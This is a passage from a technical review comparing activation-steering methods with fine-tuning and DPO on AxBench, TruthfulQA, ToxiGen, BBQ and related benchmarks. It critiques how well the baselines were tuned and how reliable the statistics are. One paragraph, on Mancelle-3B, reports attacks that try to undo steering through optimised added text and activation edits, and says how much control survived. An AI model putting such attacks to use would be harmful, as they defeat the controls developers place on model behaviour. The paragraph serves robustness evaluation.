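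Yuanpu Cao and colleagues introduced bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) in 2024. It trains a vector on a two-directional version of the DPO loss. Let y⁺ be the reply with the wanted behaviour and y⁻ an ordinary reply. At each step, the training program picks d = +1 or d = −1 at random and adds d·w to the activations, which gives the steered model π_d. The loss is:

L = −log σ(dβ · {log[π_d(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π_d(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)]})

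With d = +1, this is the DPO loss with the unsteered model π₀ as the reference. With d = −1, the program subtracts the vector and the two replies swap roles, so training favours the ordinary reply. The same vector should then produce the behaviour when added and prevent it when subtracted.

A reference model makes less sense when the target is something the model would almost never write, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. That is the argument of Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, for a method they call reference-free preference steering (RePS). It drops the two ratios and divides each reply's log-probability by its length in tokens, |y|:

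Δ = (b/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺|x) − (1/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻|x)

π is the steered model, and the loss is −log σ(Δ). The weight b is log π₀(y⁻|x) − log π₀(y⁺|x) or 1, whichever is larger. RePS therefore still uses the probabilities of the original model, π₀, but only to set this weight.

That weight can be very large. Suppose both replies have 100 tokens, and the unsteered model gives the tokens an average log-probability of −0.5 in the ordinary reply and −2 in the wanted one. The totals are −50 and −200, so b is 150. The loss then puts 150 times as much weight on raising the wanted reply as on lowering the ordinary one. As the formula stands, this makes this half of RePS close to a scaled-up SFT loss. Wu, Yu and colleagues also found that RePS and the SFT loss gave vectors for the same concept that had high cosine similarity.

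The other half, a suppression step, is less like SFT. BiPO subtracts the same vector from every activation. RePS removes only the part of an activation that already points along w:

h − [max(h · w, 0)/‖w‖²] w

Training then favours the ordinary reply. Take w = (1, 2), so ‖w‖² = 5. The activation h = (0.25, 1.0) has h · w = 2.25, so the step subtracts (2.25/5)w = 0.45w and leaves (−0.2, 0.1), which is perpendicular to w. The activation (0.2, −1.2) has a negative dot product with w, so the step doesn't change it.

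### Representation fine-tuning

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2024, trains an edit that depends on the activation it changes. Its strongest version, LoReFT, replaces h with:

h + Rᵀ(Wh + c − Rh)

R has a few perpendicular rows of length 1, so Rh measures the activation h along a few directions. LoReFT replaces those measurements with new values computed using the learned matrix W and vector c, and leaves everything perpendicular to the rows of R unchanged. This lets it move each activation towards a target instead of shifting them all by the same amount, as a fixed vector does.

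LoReFT is a form of steering because it edits activations as the model runs and leaves the model's weights unchanged. But papers often group it with fine-tuning, because it is trained by gradient descent and has many more parameters than a steering vector.

A simpler relative, ReFT-r1, trains one vector both to detect a concept and to steer the model. During training, it measures how strongly the text's activations already point along the vector and uses the average of the highest values as the steering strength. A penalty keeps the other values low so that the vector can detect the concept. At test time, ReFT-r1 steers with a fixed vector, as the mean-difference method does.

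### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of these methods on shared data. It tests concept insertion, which means getting a model to include an unrelated idea in its answer while still answering the question. It uses two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer.

Each concept has 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 replies that bring in the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary ones. For the concept "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects", one question is about what a fixed asset is in finance, and the desired reply compares it to a protein structure that supports an organisation's metabolism.

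For the test, Wu, Arora and colleagues gave the steered model ten new instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. They used five instructions to choose the best strength for that concept and the other five to score it. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), how closely it related to the instruction (i) and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

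3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, instruction and fluency ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0. In one example, the instruction was to explain natural selection and the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". A prompted reply with ratings of 1, 2 and 2 scores 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, and a ReFT-r1 reply with ratings of 1, 1 and 2 scores 1.2. Another ReFT-r1 reply, at a lower strength, compared natural selection to a playground. It was rated 0 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scores 0, although the ordinary average of its ratings is 1.

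Low averages on AxBench mostly reflect replies that scored zero, because the lowest score above zero is 1, given when all three ratings are 1. A method that averages 0.239 must therefore have scored zero on at least 76% of its replies.

| Method | What it changes | How researchers fit it | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input text | GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
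| LoReFT | Activations at four layers | SFT loss | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.741 |
| Full SFT | All weights | SFT loss | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Weights at four layers | SFT loss | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One vector | SFT loss plus detection penalty | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | One vector | Averaging | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
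| Sparse autoencoder | One vector | Training without labels | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | One vector | Classifier | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| SFT-loss vector | One vector | SFT loss | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.026 |

(Prompting doesn't act at a layer. Its scores differ between columns because each layer has its own list of concepts.)

Prompting's lead comes almost entirely from the 9B model. On the 2B model, prompting was level with LoReFT, and full SFT was close behind. The average for full SFT covers only the 2B model and 20 concepts, so it isn't comparable with the other averages. The prompting result seems solid, because *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated it on Gemma-2-9B with prompts averaging 93 tokens and got a score of 1.079.

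Every method could draw on the same pool of data, but they used it differently. SFT, LoRA and LoReFT trained only on the 72 replies with the concept. Prompting needed only the concept's description.

The data put the mean difference at a particular disadvantage, because the 72 replies with the concept answered different instructions from the 72 without it and came from a different model. Its vector therefore mixes the concept with differences in subject matter and with the difference in style between GPT-4o-mini and Gemma. The score of 0.239 is a fair result for a mean difference built from unmatched examples, but one built from matched pairs would probably score higher.

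Wu, Arora and colleagues also chose the training settings for the SFT-loss vector and ReFT-r1 by how well the vectors detected concepts in text, which is a poor guide to how well they steer. The linear probe scored 0.940 on detection, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.098 on steering. The SFT-loss vector scored 0.912 on detection and 0.026 on steering.

Finally, the training instructions depended on the type of concept, while the test used general requests for every concept. For mathematical concepts, for example, the training instructions were school mathematics problems. Wu, Yu and colleagues later suggested that this mismatch hurt every method that needs training but did not affect prompting.

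### Separating the objective from the part

The vector with the lowest score in AxBench was trained by gradient descent on the SFT loss, but Wu, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of vector on the same loss and raised its score at layer 20 of the 9B model from 0.024 to 0.788. They chose the settings by steering score, used higher learning rates and trained for longer. They also drew the steering strength at random from a fixed list at each training step, which made the results much less sensitive to the other settings. In their experiments, such details affected the results more than the choice of objective did, except that BiPO failed.

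Those experiments tested each of three objectives on each of three parts of the model. For each concept, the data were AxBench's 72 concept replies plus an ordinary reply to each of the same instructions, which gave 72 true pairs. The table shows the scores at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model, which was not tested with BiPO.

| What the objective trains | 9B, BiPO | 9B, SFT loss | 9B, RePS | 27B, SFT loss | 27B, RePS |
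|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | 0.217 | 0.788 | 0.892 | 1.228 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.209 | 0.578 | 0.631 | 0.974 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, rank 4 | 0.075 | 0.722 | 0.757 | 0.129 | 0.436 |

Under RePS, the single vector beat LoRA by 0.26 on the 9B model and 0.29 on the 27B model. It also scored higher under the SFT loss, by 0.21 and 0.25, so its lead doesn't depend on RePS. On a 12B model trained with RePS, the vector scored 1.230 and LoRA 0.950.

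LoRA scored higher in the other settings, though only slightly at layer 31 of the 9B model (0.633 to the vector's 0.624). On the 2B model, LoRA scored 0.798 to the vector's 0.756 on one list of concepts and 0.793 to 0.606 on the other.

RePS improved on the SFT loss less in the larger models. It raised the vector's score by 0.10 at layer 20 of the 9B model, but by only 0.04 at 27B and 0.01 at 12B. When Wu, Yu and colleagues repeated some training runs with identical settings on three concepts, the best scores differed by up to 0.05. Averages over 100 concepts should vary less, but gains of 0.01 to 0.04 from a single run are weak evidence that RePS is better.

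Prompting still did better on these larger models, scoring 1.075 at layer 20 of the 9B model and 1.547 on the 27B model. On the 2B model, LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS both beat prompting. The scores don't show that steering works better as models grow, because the 12B and 27B tests allowed replies of 768 tokens instead of 128, and longer replies generally scored higher. Those tests also used improved training data.

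Wu, Yu and colleagues warn that a more exhaustive search of settings might raise LoRA's and LoReFT's scores, and the details of their search support this. On Gemma-2 they tried learning rates of 0.04 and 0.08 for every method, at least eight times the highest rate that Wu, Arora and colleagues had tried for LoRA. With the SFT loss, LoRA scored slightly lower than in AxBench (0.578 against 0.602). They lowered the rates for the 27B model, but LoRA with RePS did best at the lowest rate they tried, so an even lower one might have worked better. They also searched for the best layer for the vector but kept LoRA's four layers fixed.

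A later result on the 2B model suggests that tuning can matter a great deal. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports scores of 0.914 for a rank-8 LoRA and 0.867 for a "shift adapter", a smaller trained change, across 500 AxBench concepts. Both are well above the earlier scores for that model, including the score for prompting, though differences in protocol could explain part of the rise. The gap between the two methods is a safer comparison. It is 0.047, with a confidence interval of 0.021 to 0.072, which suggests that a well-tuned LoRA has a small advantage over a simpler edit in the 2B model. It is still unclear whether tuning would also reverse the vector's lead at 27B.

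BiPO scored badly with all three parts. Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the reference model, which keeps the steered model close to its usual behaviour. Their results are consistent with this explanation, but RePS also differs from BiPO in its length normalisation, weighting and suppression step, and they trained BiPO at a fixed strength but the other two objectives at random strengths. Alex Turner and colleagues also found BiPO less effective on Google's much larger Gemini models.

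None of these experiments includes ordinary DPO. LoRA trained with BiPO is the nearest equivalent, but it has to learn both the behaviour and its opposite with one set of weights, which DPO does not require.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature has a direction that can serve as a steering vector. Training needs no labels, so what each feature represents has to be worked out afterwards. AxBench took its feature descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public database that uses language models to write them.

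A score of 0.165 could therefore mean that the features steer badly or that their descriptions are wrong. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledged the second possibility and tried choosing, for each concept, the feature that best detected it in the training data. The score fell slightly, to 0.157.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that better labels solve much of the problem. They ran Gemma-2-9B on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, then found the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped rare tags and any features with little direct effect on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches from each site.

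With features from several of the sites, steering scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting. The result held at a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to develop the method. Random features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as in AxBench, so the improvement didn't come from the test set-up alone.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen used LoRA's old scores and did not train it on the new topics. The new labels are short, familiar topics, and prompting also scored higher on them than on the AxBench concepts, so LoRA would probably have improved too.

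They also reversed the task. AxBench starts from a concept and tests how well each method produces it, whereas their procedure starts from the features and keeps those with the clearest matching topic. This shows that some features steer well when labelled correctly, but not that a suitable feature exists for a behaviour a developer chose in advance. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

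Jørgensen and Hansen also found errors in the AxBench judge's ratings. The judge rated the concept as absent from one reply steered towards Spain, although the reply contained computer code with a comment and a greeting in Spanish. A small trial with students gave no clear evidence that such errors favour one method over another.

### Building the control into pretraining

Steering and fine-tuning both modify a finished model. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, from the start to accept steering. It has a second input for a list of topics. An encoder processes the list, and the part of the model that generates text can read the encoder's output but cannot alter it.

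During pretraining, the model received a list of topics describing the text it was about to predict. The topics came from a set of 844 that Castillo and colleagues built by grouping sparse-autoencoder features from another model. They also joined unrelated passages at 15% of the boundaries between segments, so that the preceding text was sometimes useless and the model had to rely on the list. Users steer the finished model by changing the list.

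The tests covered 100 AxBench concepts, and the main baseline was Pythia-2.8B, which is similar to Mancelle-3B in size and training. Mancelle-3B inserted concepts more strongly than Pythia did with prompting, LoRA, a linear probe or a mean difference. The mean difference came close only at strengths where text quality had collapsed.

The data for that comparison were not equal, because Mancelle-3B's fine-tuning included 361,000 steered conversations and this version of Pythia's did not. When Castillo and colleagues trained Pythia on those conversations, with the concept stated in the prompt, it inserted concepts more strongly than Mancelle-3B. Much of the advantage in ordinary use may therefore come from training on steered examples. A comparison at 400 million parameters gives better evidence for the design itself, because a conventional model of the same size, trained on the same data,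 steered much less well.

The separate input had a clearer advantage when an attacker tried to undo the steering. In one test, where an automated search wrote text to add to the user's instruction, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score and the specially trained Pythia kept 85%. Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, two stronger open models steered by prompts, kept only 26% and 19%. A stronger attack, which used gradients to optimise the added input, left Mancelle-3B with 81% and the trained Pythia with 42% or less. Attacks that changed activations inside the model weakened Mancelle-3B about as much as they weakened the other methods.

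Only someone who can pretrain a model can use this approach, and Mancelle-3B is a weak model, scoring 35% on MMLU compared with 57% for Qwen2.5-3B. The mean difference again did badly on concept insertion, this time on models outside the Gemma family, and that finding is more useful to anyone choosing between steering and fine-tuning an existing model.

### From concepts to truthfulness and bias

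Concept insertion is a good test of whether a method can make a model do something unusual. Because the experiments use hundreds of concepts, an unusually good or bad result on one has little effect on the overall result. They give strong evidence that a trained vector can be far more effective than an averaged one, so a weak result for mean differences should not count against steering in general.

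A fixed vector suits a concept, which stays the same whatever the question, but the words that make an answer true change with every question. A model may also need correcting on a common misconception but not on an ordinary factual question. Gated steering could therefore be more useful for truthfulness than for concepts. Wu, Yu and colleagues found no meaningful gain from two learned gates on concept insertion, but that task requires a change on every prompt.

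AxBench also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. For the second rating, the judge is instructed to check only whether the reply is on the same topic as the request, and it can apply even that standard loosely. In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a steered model was asked for names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school. It suggested dinosaur-themed names, including "Dino Pals" and "Jurassic Jigs", and received the full 2 points for following the instruction.

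The ranking of objectives on AxBench may not carry over to truthfulness. RePS drops the reference model that BiPO uses, because concept insertion requires replies that the original model would hardly ever produce. A truthful answer often already has a fairly high probability under the original model, so staying close to that model could be an advantage. BiPO's low AxBench scores are therefore poor evidence about its effect on truthfulness.

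The nearest equivalent to a bias or toxicity test is concept suppression. Wu, Yu and colleagues rewrote the test instructions to call for a concept, applied the vectors with negative strengths and reversed the concept rating, so that responses scored well for leaving the concept out. Prompting was again best, scoring 1.447 at layer 20 of the 9B model, against 1.154 for the SFT-loss vector and 1.100 for the RePS vector. At 27B, the scores were 1.258, 0.940 and 1.031. Prompting lost its lead under adversarial prompts. On the Gemma-2 models, the RePS vector did slightly worse than the SFT-loss vector in all four settings without adversarial prompts, but better in three of the four with them.

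Even this is only a partial guide, because suppressing a topic is different from removing a stereotyped claim about a group. A model that stopped mentioning grandfathers would do well on a suppression test but fail the BBQ stories in which the grandfather is the correct answer.

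## A direct comparison on truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Nguyen and colleagues compared steering with SFT and ordinary DPO in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (ToxiGen) and bias (BBQ), which AxBench doesn't cover. AxBench and its follow-ups also leave out ordinary DPO. Nguyen and colleagues' own steering method, MAT-Steer, came first on every benchmark with every model, but some of the methods it beat could probably have done better.

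MAT-Steer is meant to change several behaviours at once without the changes conflicting. Asked "How has immigration harmed the job market?", a model steered only towards helpfulness might accept that immigration did harm, while one steered only away from bias might refuse to answer. MAT-Steer has a separate steering vector for each behaviour, each with a gate that sets how much of the vector to add at each token.

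### How the gates work

The gate for behaviour t turns an activation a into a number between 0 and 1:

G_t(a) = σ(w_t · a + b_t)

Here σ is the function from the DPO loss, w_t is a learned vector of weights and b_t is a learned constant. With a steering vector θ_t for each behaviour, the edited activation is:

a + Σ G_t(a) θ_t

Training sets the length of the vector θ_t and the gate adds some fraction of it, so there is no separate steering strength to choose. For three behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B, the method learns 24,579 parameters, all for layer 14. A final step rescales the edited activation to its original length, so the edit changes only its direction.

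If θ = v = (1, 2), w = (−2, −2) and b = 0 in the earlier worked example, the gate is mostly open when the log-odds of the true answer are well below zero and mostly shut when they are well above zero. The table gives these log-odds for the example's three activations.

| Activation | No change | Fixed vector, strength 0.5 | Rank-one LoRA | Gate value | Gated vector, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
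| (0.2, −1.2) | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.64 |
| (0.25, 1.0) | 1.25 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.08 | 1.27 |
| (−0.2, 1.2) | 1.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.12 | 1.15 |

Here the gate avoids the unneeded changes that the fixed vector makes and the harm that the LoRA addition does to the third answer. The gate's value never falls below zero, so it can't reverse the vector.

These results depend on whether a linear classifier can identify which activations need correcting. To check the toxicity gate, Nguyen and colleagues ran the steered Llama model on 100 toxic and 100 neutral sentences from ParaDetox, a dataset for rewriting offensive text. The gate averaged 0.61 on the toxic sentences and 0.08 on the neutral ones, while the gates for the other behaviours averaged 0.14 and 0.12. Steering turned 86% of the toxic samples neutral. This is good evidence that the toxicity gate is selective, but offensive words are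 fairly easy to detect. The truthfulness gate's task is harder, since a question about breaking a mirror contains nothing false. That gate had no equivalent test.

Steering strength can also be varied without a learned gate. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, measure how far each activation lies along the steering vector and move the activation to a chosen position along it. If the target in the worked example is the position of (0.25, 1.0), this adds 0.89v to the first activation, nothing to the second and 0.01v to the third, much as the gate does. In their experiments, this method steered about as well as a fixed vector. *Restoring Model Alignment via Honesty Activation Steering* describes a related method that edits a token only when its activation is on the misaligned side.

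*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) measures the benefit of varying the edit. On commonsense and mathematics questions, its adaptive method gave Gemma-2-9B an average accuracy of 83.96%. Replacing the input-dependent edit with a fixed mean difference reduced this to 82.05%, and using one strength for all the steered components reduced it to 83.04%. These effects are modest and give little reason to expect a gain of ten points from gating alone.

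### How MAT-Steer learns its vectors and gates

MAT-Steer trains its vectors and gates to make the activations of undesired examples resemble those of desired ones. It measures the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two whole collections of activations, so the examples don't have to come in pairs:

MMD² = mean k(p, p′) + mean k(n, n′) − 2 · mean k(p, n)

Here p and p′ are activations from desired examples, and n and n′ are edited activations from undesired ones. The similarity k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/8) is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The total is zero when the desired and edited activations have the same distribution.

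MMD also responds to differences in spread, which a mean difference misses. In one dimension, a pair of activations at −1 and 1 has the same mean as a pair at 0 and 0, but the MMD² between the pairs is about 0.04. This extra information is useful with a gate, which can change the spread by moving some activations further than others, but not with a fixed vector, which shifts every activation by the same amount.

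Like the mean difference, this loss only compares activations at the steered layer and takes no account of what later layers do with them.

Penalties in the loss keep the edits small and separate:

- The preservation penalty adds up the squared gate values on desired examples, where no edit should be necessary.
- The sparsity penalty adds up the gate values on undesired examples, so a gate opens only where that reduces the mismatch enough to be worth it.
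- The orthogonality penalty adds up the squared cosines between the vectors for different behaviours, which pushes the vectors towards being perpendicular.

The first two have a weight of 0.9 and the orthogonality penalty has a weight of 0.1. Nguyen and colleagues chose these weights by searching in steps of 0.1 on a development set.

Vectors for related traits can interfere with each other. When Ogasawara and colleagues used two ordinary vectors to make a model warmer and less sycophantic, its warmth score fell from 61.5 to 30.0. When they changed coordinates so that they could adjust each trait separately, the score fell only to 42.0, with the same reduction in sycophancy. Unlike MAT-Steer, their method needs no joint training. *ORBIT* (2026) points out that learned methods like MAT-Steer need retraining whenever the set of behaviours changes.

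Nguyen and colleagues edit the query's tokens when the steered model runs, which is hard to explain given how they train MAT-Steer. Training uses the activations of every token in the question and the answer. In models like these, each activation depends only on the text so far, so a question's tokens have the same activations whether a true or a false answer follows. For TruthfulQA, the matching loss therefore does nothing to open the gates on question tokens, and the penalties push them shut. If the query includes the answer under evaluation, though, a gate might detect a false answer after its first few words and lower its probability. That would raise the MC2 score, but it might help less when the model has to write its own answer.

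### Scores on the three benchmarks

Each method was trained on the three training sets combined and evaluated on each benchmark separately. SFT and DPO used LoRA. The table also includes LITO, an extension of ITI that learns how strongly to intervene. The TruthfulQA figures are MC2 scores and the others are multiple-choice accuracies, all in per cent.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | BBQ | Qwen2.5-7B: TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | BBQ |
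|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 49.91 | 48.10 | 51.77 | 54.06 | 52.27 | 56.71 |
| Few-shot prompting | 55.32 | 51.26 | 56.46 | 57.12 | 55.65 | 58.26 |
| SFT | 54.02 | 55.51 | 57.29 | 56.52 | 57.76 | 60.78 |
| DPO | 56.10 | 55.94 | 57.51 | 59.56 | 55.45 | 60.43 |
| ITI | 52.68 | 52.55 | 53.45 | 58.09 | 58.15 | 59.74 |
| LITO | 58.63 | 54.08 | 58.14 | 62.37 | 58.29 | 60.34 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 | 64.36 | 60.41 | 62.59 |

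On the Llama model, MAT-Steer beat DPO, the better of the two trained baselines, by 5.8 points on TruthfulQA, 1.7 on ToxiGen and 2.8 on BBQ. It beat SFT by 7.9 points on TruthfulQA.

In this table, whether steering beats training depends on the steering method and the model. With Llama-3.1-8B, ITI did worse than both SFT and DPO on all three benchmarks. With the chat version of that model, it also did worse in every comparison, by 2.8 to 5.7 points. With Qwen2.5-7B, it beat SFT on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen, and beat DPO on ToxiGen.

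ITI was also at a disadvantage. Nguyen and colleagues searched 13 layers and a grid of penalty weights for MAT-Steer, but took the settings for the steering baselines from the original papers. Li and colleagues had tuned ITI's settings for a different model, LLaMA-7B. Training on the combined data seems to leave ITI with a single set of directions for truthfulness, toxicity and bias, while MAT-Steer has a vector for each.

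The same conflict between behaviours doesn't seem to explain why SFT did worse than MAT-Steer. If it did, training a separate LoRA adapter for each behaviour should have helped. On Llama-3.1-8B, merging three such adapters gave lower scores than ordinary SFT on all three benchmarks, and training a router to choose between adapters gave 55.09, 55.02 and 56.81, about the same as SFT.

The ToxiGen results are hard to interpret because the scores are so low. If each item has two options, as the toxic and harmless labels suggest, random guessing would score about 50%. The unchanged Llama model scored below 50%, and even MAT-Steer scored less than eight points above 50%.

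MAT-Steer's lead over SFT was smaller on TruthfulQA's free-form questions than on MC2. Nguyen and colleagues had the Llama model write its own answers and measured how often the wording was closer to a true reference answer than to a false one. MAT-Steer scored 45.97%, which was 2.1 points above SFT's 43.83%, and ITI scored 41.58%. They present this as a check on fluency, which it measures poorly, but it gives some evidence about truthfulness. The two scales differ, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that MC2 overstates the benefit.

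### The ablation

To find out which parts of MAT-Steer matter, Nguyen and colleagues tested variants of it on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B. They added each penalty separately to the matching loss, then removed each component separately from the full method.

| Version | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| No change | 49.91 |
| Matching loss only | 53.82 |
| Matching loss and orthogonality | 54.37 |
| Matching loss and preservation | 55.48 |
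| Matching loss and sparsity | 56.73 |
| Full method without preservation | 57.37 |
| Full method without sparsity | 58.08 |
| Full method without orthogonality | 59.69 |
| Full method without rescaling | 59.88 |
| Full method | 61.94 |

The matching loss alone did slightly worse than SFT, so MAT-Steer's lead comes from the other components. Removing the penalties that keep the gates shut lowered performance most, by 4.6 points for the preservation penalty and 3.9 for the sparsity penalty. This fits the idea that steering every token does harm as well as good, though the ablation doesn't include a version with the same training and a gate fixed at 1, which would have tested gating directly.

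A separate experiment on which tokens to steer comes close to that test, but its table contains an error. The table is labelled Llama-3.1-8B, and the MAT-Steer row has the Llama scores, but the row for the unchanged model repeats the Qwen2.5-7B scores of 54.06, 52.27 and 56.71. Two of the three scores for steering every token, 58.09 and 59.74, are the same as ITI's on Qwen.

In the table as printed, using the gates to choose which tokens to steer beat steering every token by 3.9 points on TruthfulQA, 1.7 on ToxiGen and 0.6 on BBQ. If every row except MAT-Steer's came from Qwen, the comparison should use MAT-Steer's Qwen scores, which would widen the leads to 6.3, 4.5 and 2.9 points. The mistake may understate the value of the gates, but the table isn't enough to confirm this or rule it out.

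### Open-ended replies and misleading contexts

HelpSteer is a dataset of prompts and replies with human ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nguyen and colleagues treated ratings of 3 and 4 as desired and the rest as undesired. They had 500 desired and 500 undesired examples for each attribute, and used 40% of the data for training. GPT-4o then rated new replies on the same five attributes, and the reply with the higher average rating won.

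MAT-Steer won 59.75% of its comparisons with SFT, 62.88% with DPO, 67.59% with few-shot prompting and 71.56% with ITI. It won 55.82% against LITO, the closest competitor. Its margin over SFT grew by 5.65 points as the number of attributes rose from one to four. This growth is better evidence for its method of combining behaviours than the question-answering results are.

The scoring behind these win rates counts verbosity and complexity in a reply's favour, so a method could win with longer, more elaborate replies that were no more correct or helpful. The combined win rates don't show which attributes made the difference. In a test on HH-RLHF, a set of assistant-style conversations, GPT-4o rated MAT-Steer above SFT in 62.35% of cases. The vectors for that test came from the three question-answering datasets, so the improvement carried over to a different kind of task.

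The result on FaithEval is more confusing. This benchmark gives the model a passage with a false claim, such as that wood is magnetic, and asks a related question. MAT-Steer, which was not trained on FaithEval data, scored 56.89%, compared with 51.20% for DPO and 48.68% for few-shot prompting. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the higher score as resistance to misleading information.

FaithEval tests whether a model stays faithful to a passage, even when the passage contradicts common sense. If answers are scored that way, a higher score means that the model accepts false statements more readily. The examples in the MAT-Steer paper are inconsistent about which answers count as correct. In one, the passage is about collecting water, but the correct reason why leaves grow at the top of trees is "to capture sunlight". In another, the correct reason why a branch floats is "Wood is magnetic", and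 buoyancy is marked wrong. Until it's clear which answers earned the points, MAT-Steer's 5.7-point lead over DPO isn't evidence of truthfulness.

### Steering on top of SFT and DPO

A developer can use steering and training together. Nguyen and colleagues also applied MAT-Steer to Llama-3.1-8B after SFT or DPO, and combined it with few-shot prompting.

| Method | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
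| MAT-Steer alone | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |
| Few-shot prompting and MAT-Steer | 62.66 | 58.34 | 63.49 |
| SFT and MAT-Steer | 61.50 | 62.83 | 64.41 |
| DPO and MAT-Steer | 63.53 | 63.09 | 64.57 |

Adding steering raised the SFT and DPO scores by 7.1 to 7.5 points on every benchmark. Compared with using MAT-Steer alone, training the model first added 4 to 5.5 points on ToxiGen and BBQ, but on TruthfulQA, DPO added only 1.6 points and SFT lowered the score by 0.4.

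SFT and MAT-Steer together scored 61.5 on TruthfulQA, 4.6 points below the 66.1 they would have reached if their separate gains had added up. On BBQ, they came within 1.4 points of the corresponding total. One explanation is that training and steering make much the same change on TruthfulQA, so doing both adds little.

The experiment doesn't establish that steering does something training can't. If SFT and DPO stopped well short of their best scores, more training or better training settings might have produced the same improvement as steering.

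### Were the trained baselines strong enough?

SFT and DPO both used LoRA adapters with rank 16 and α = 32. Training used a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and ran for "10 iterations".

That learning rate looks low for LoRA. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning across a range of learning rates, using the same α of 32 and models that included Llama-3.1-8B. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but its best learning rate was about ten times higher. The lab's *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their old learning rate by mistake when they switch to LoRA.

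A learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ is ordinary for full fine-tuning, but LoRA users more often choose about 10⁻⁴. The SFT baseline was therefore probably undertrained, and a higher rate would probably have narrowed MAT-Steer's lead. This is an inference from the published settings, not an experimental result. The rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ may have suited DPO better, since DPO usually works with lower rates than SFT.

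"10 iterations" more plausibly means ten passes through the training data than ten updates. Ten updates with 16 examples each would cover only 160 examples. The usual optimiser, Adam, moves each number by roughly the learning rate at each update, so the entries of LoRA's matrix B, which start at zero, would be no larger than about 0.00005 after ten updates. Such a tiny change probably couldn't have raised the ToxiGen score by 7.4 points, as SFT did. Ten passes through the data would also make the low learning rate less harmful.

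Nguyen and colleagues say they chose the settings for the non-steering baselines on the development set, but they don't report the learning rates they tried, which weight matrices they trained, or the value of β they used for DPO. The choice of matrices can affect results, since Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA did much worse when it changed only the attention matrices.

Weak tuning is common in this kind of research. *Learning Rate Matters* re-tests nine variants of LoRA because their reported gains over ordinary LoRA often came from fixed or narrowly tuned settings. It concludes that "vanilla LoRA may suffice". The same objection applies to MAT-Steer's comparison with LoRA, although MAT-Steer isn't a LoRA variant.

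### Sampling error and replication

The TruthfulQA test set was half of the benchmark, or about 408 questions. MAT-Steer's score of 61.94 therefore has a standard error of at most about 2.4 points, and DPO's is similar. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be up to 3.4 points, and MAT-Steer's lead of 5.8 points would be 1.7 standard errors. Both methods answered the same questions, which usually makes the uncertainty smaller, but calculating it would require the scores for each question.

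The lead over SFT is more reliable, at 2.3 standard errors on the same cautious assumption. The 3.3-point lead over LITO is only about one standard error, as are some of the smaller differences in the ablation, such as the 2.1 points for rescaling. Finding the same order on three models is some reassurance, but testing more models on the same questions doesn't remove the error from the choice of questions. There are no error bars or repeated training runs to show how much the scores vary for other reasons.

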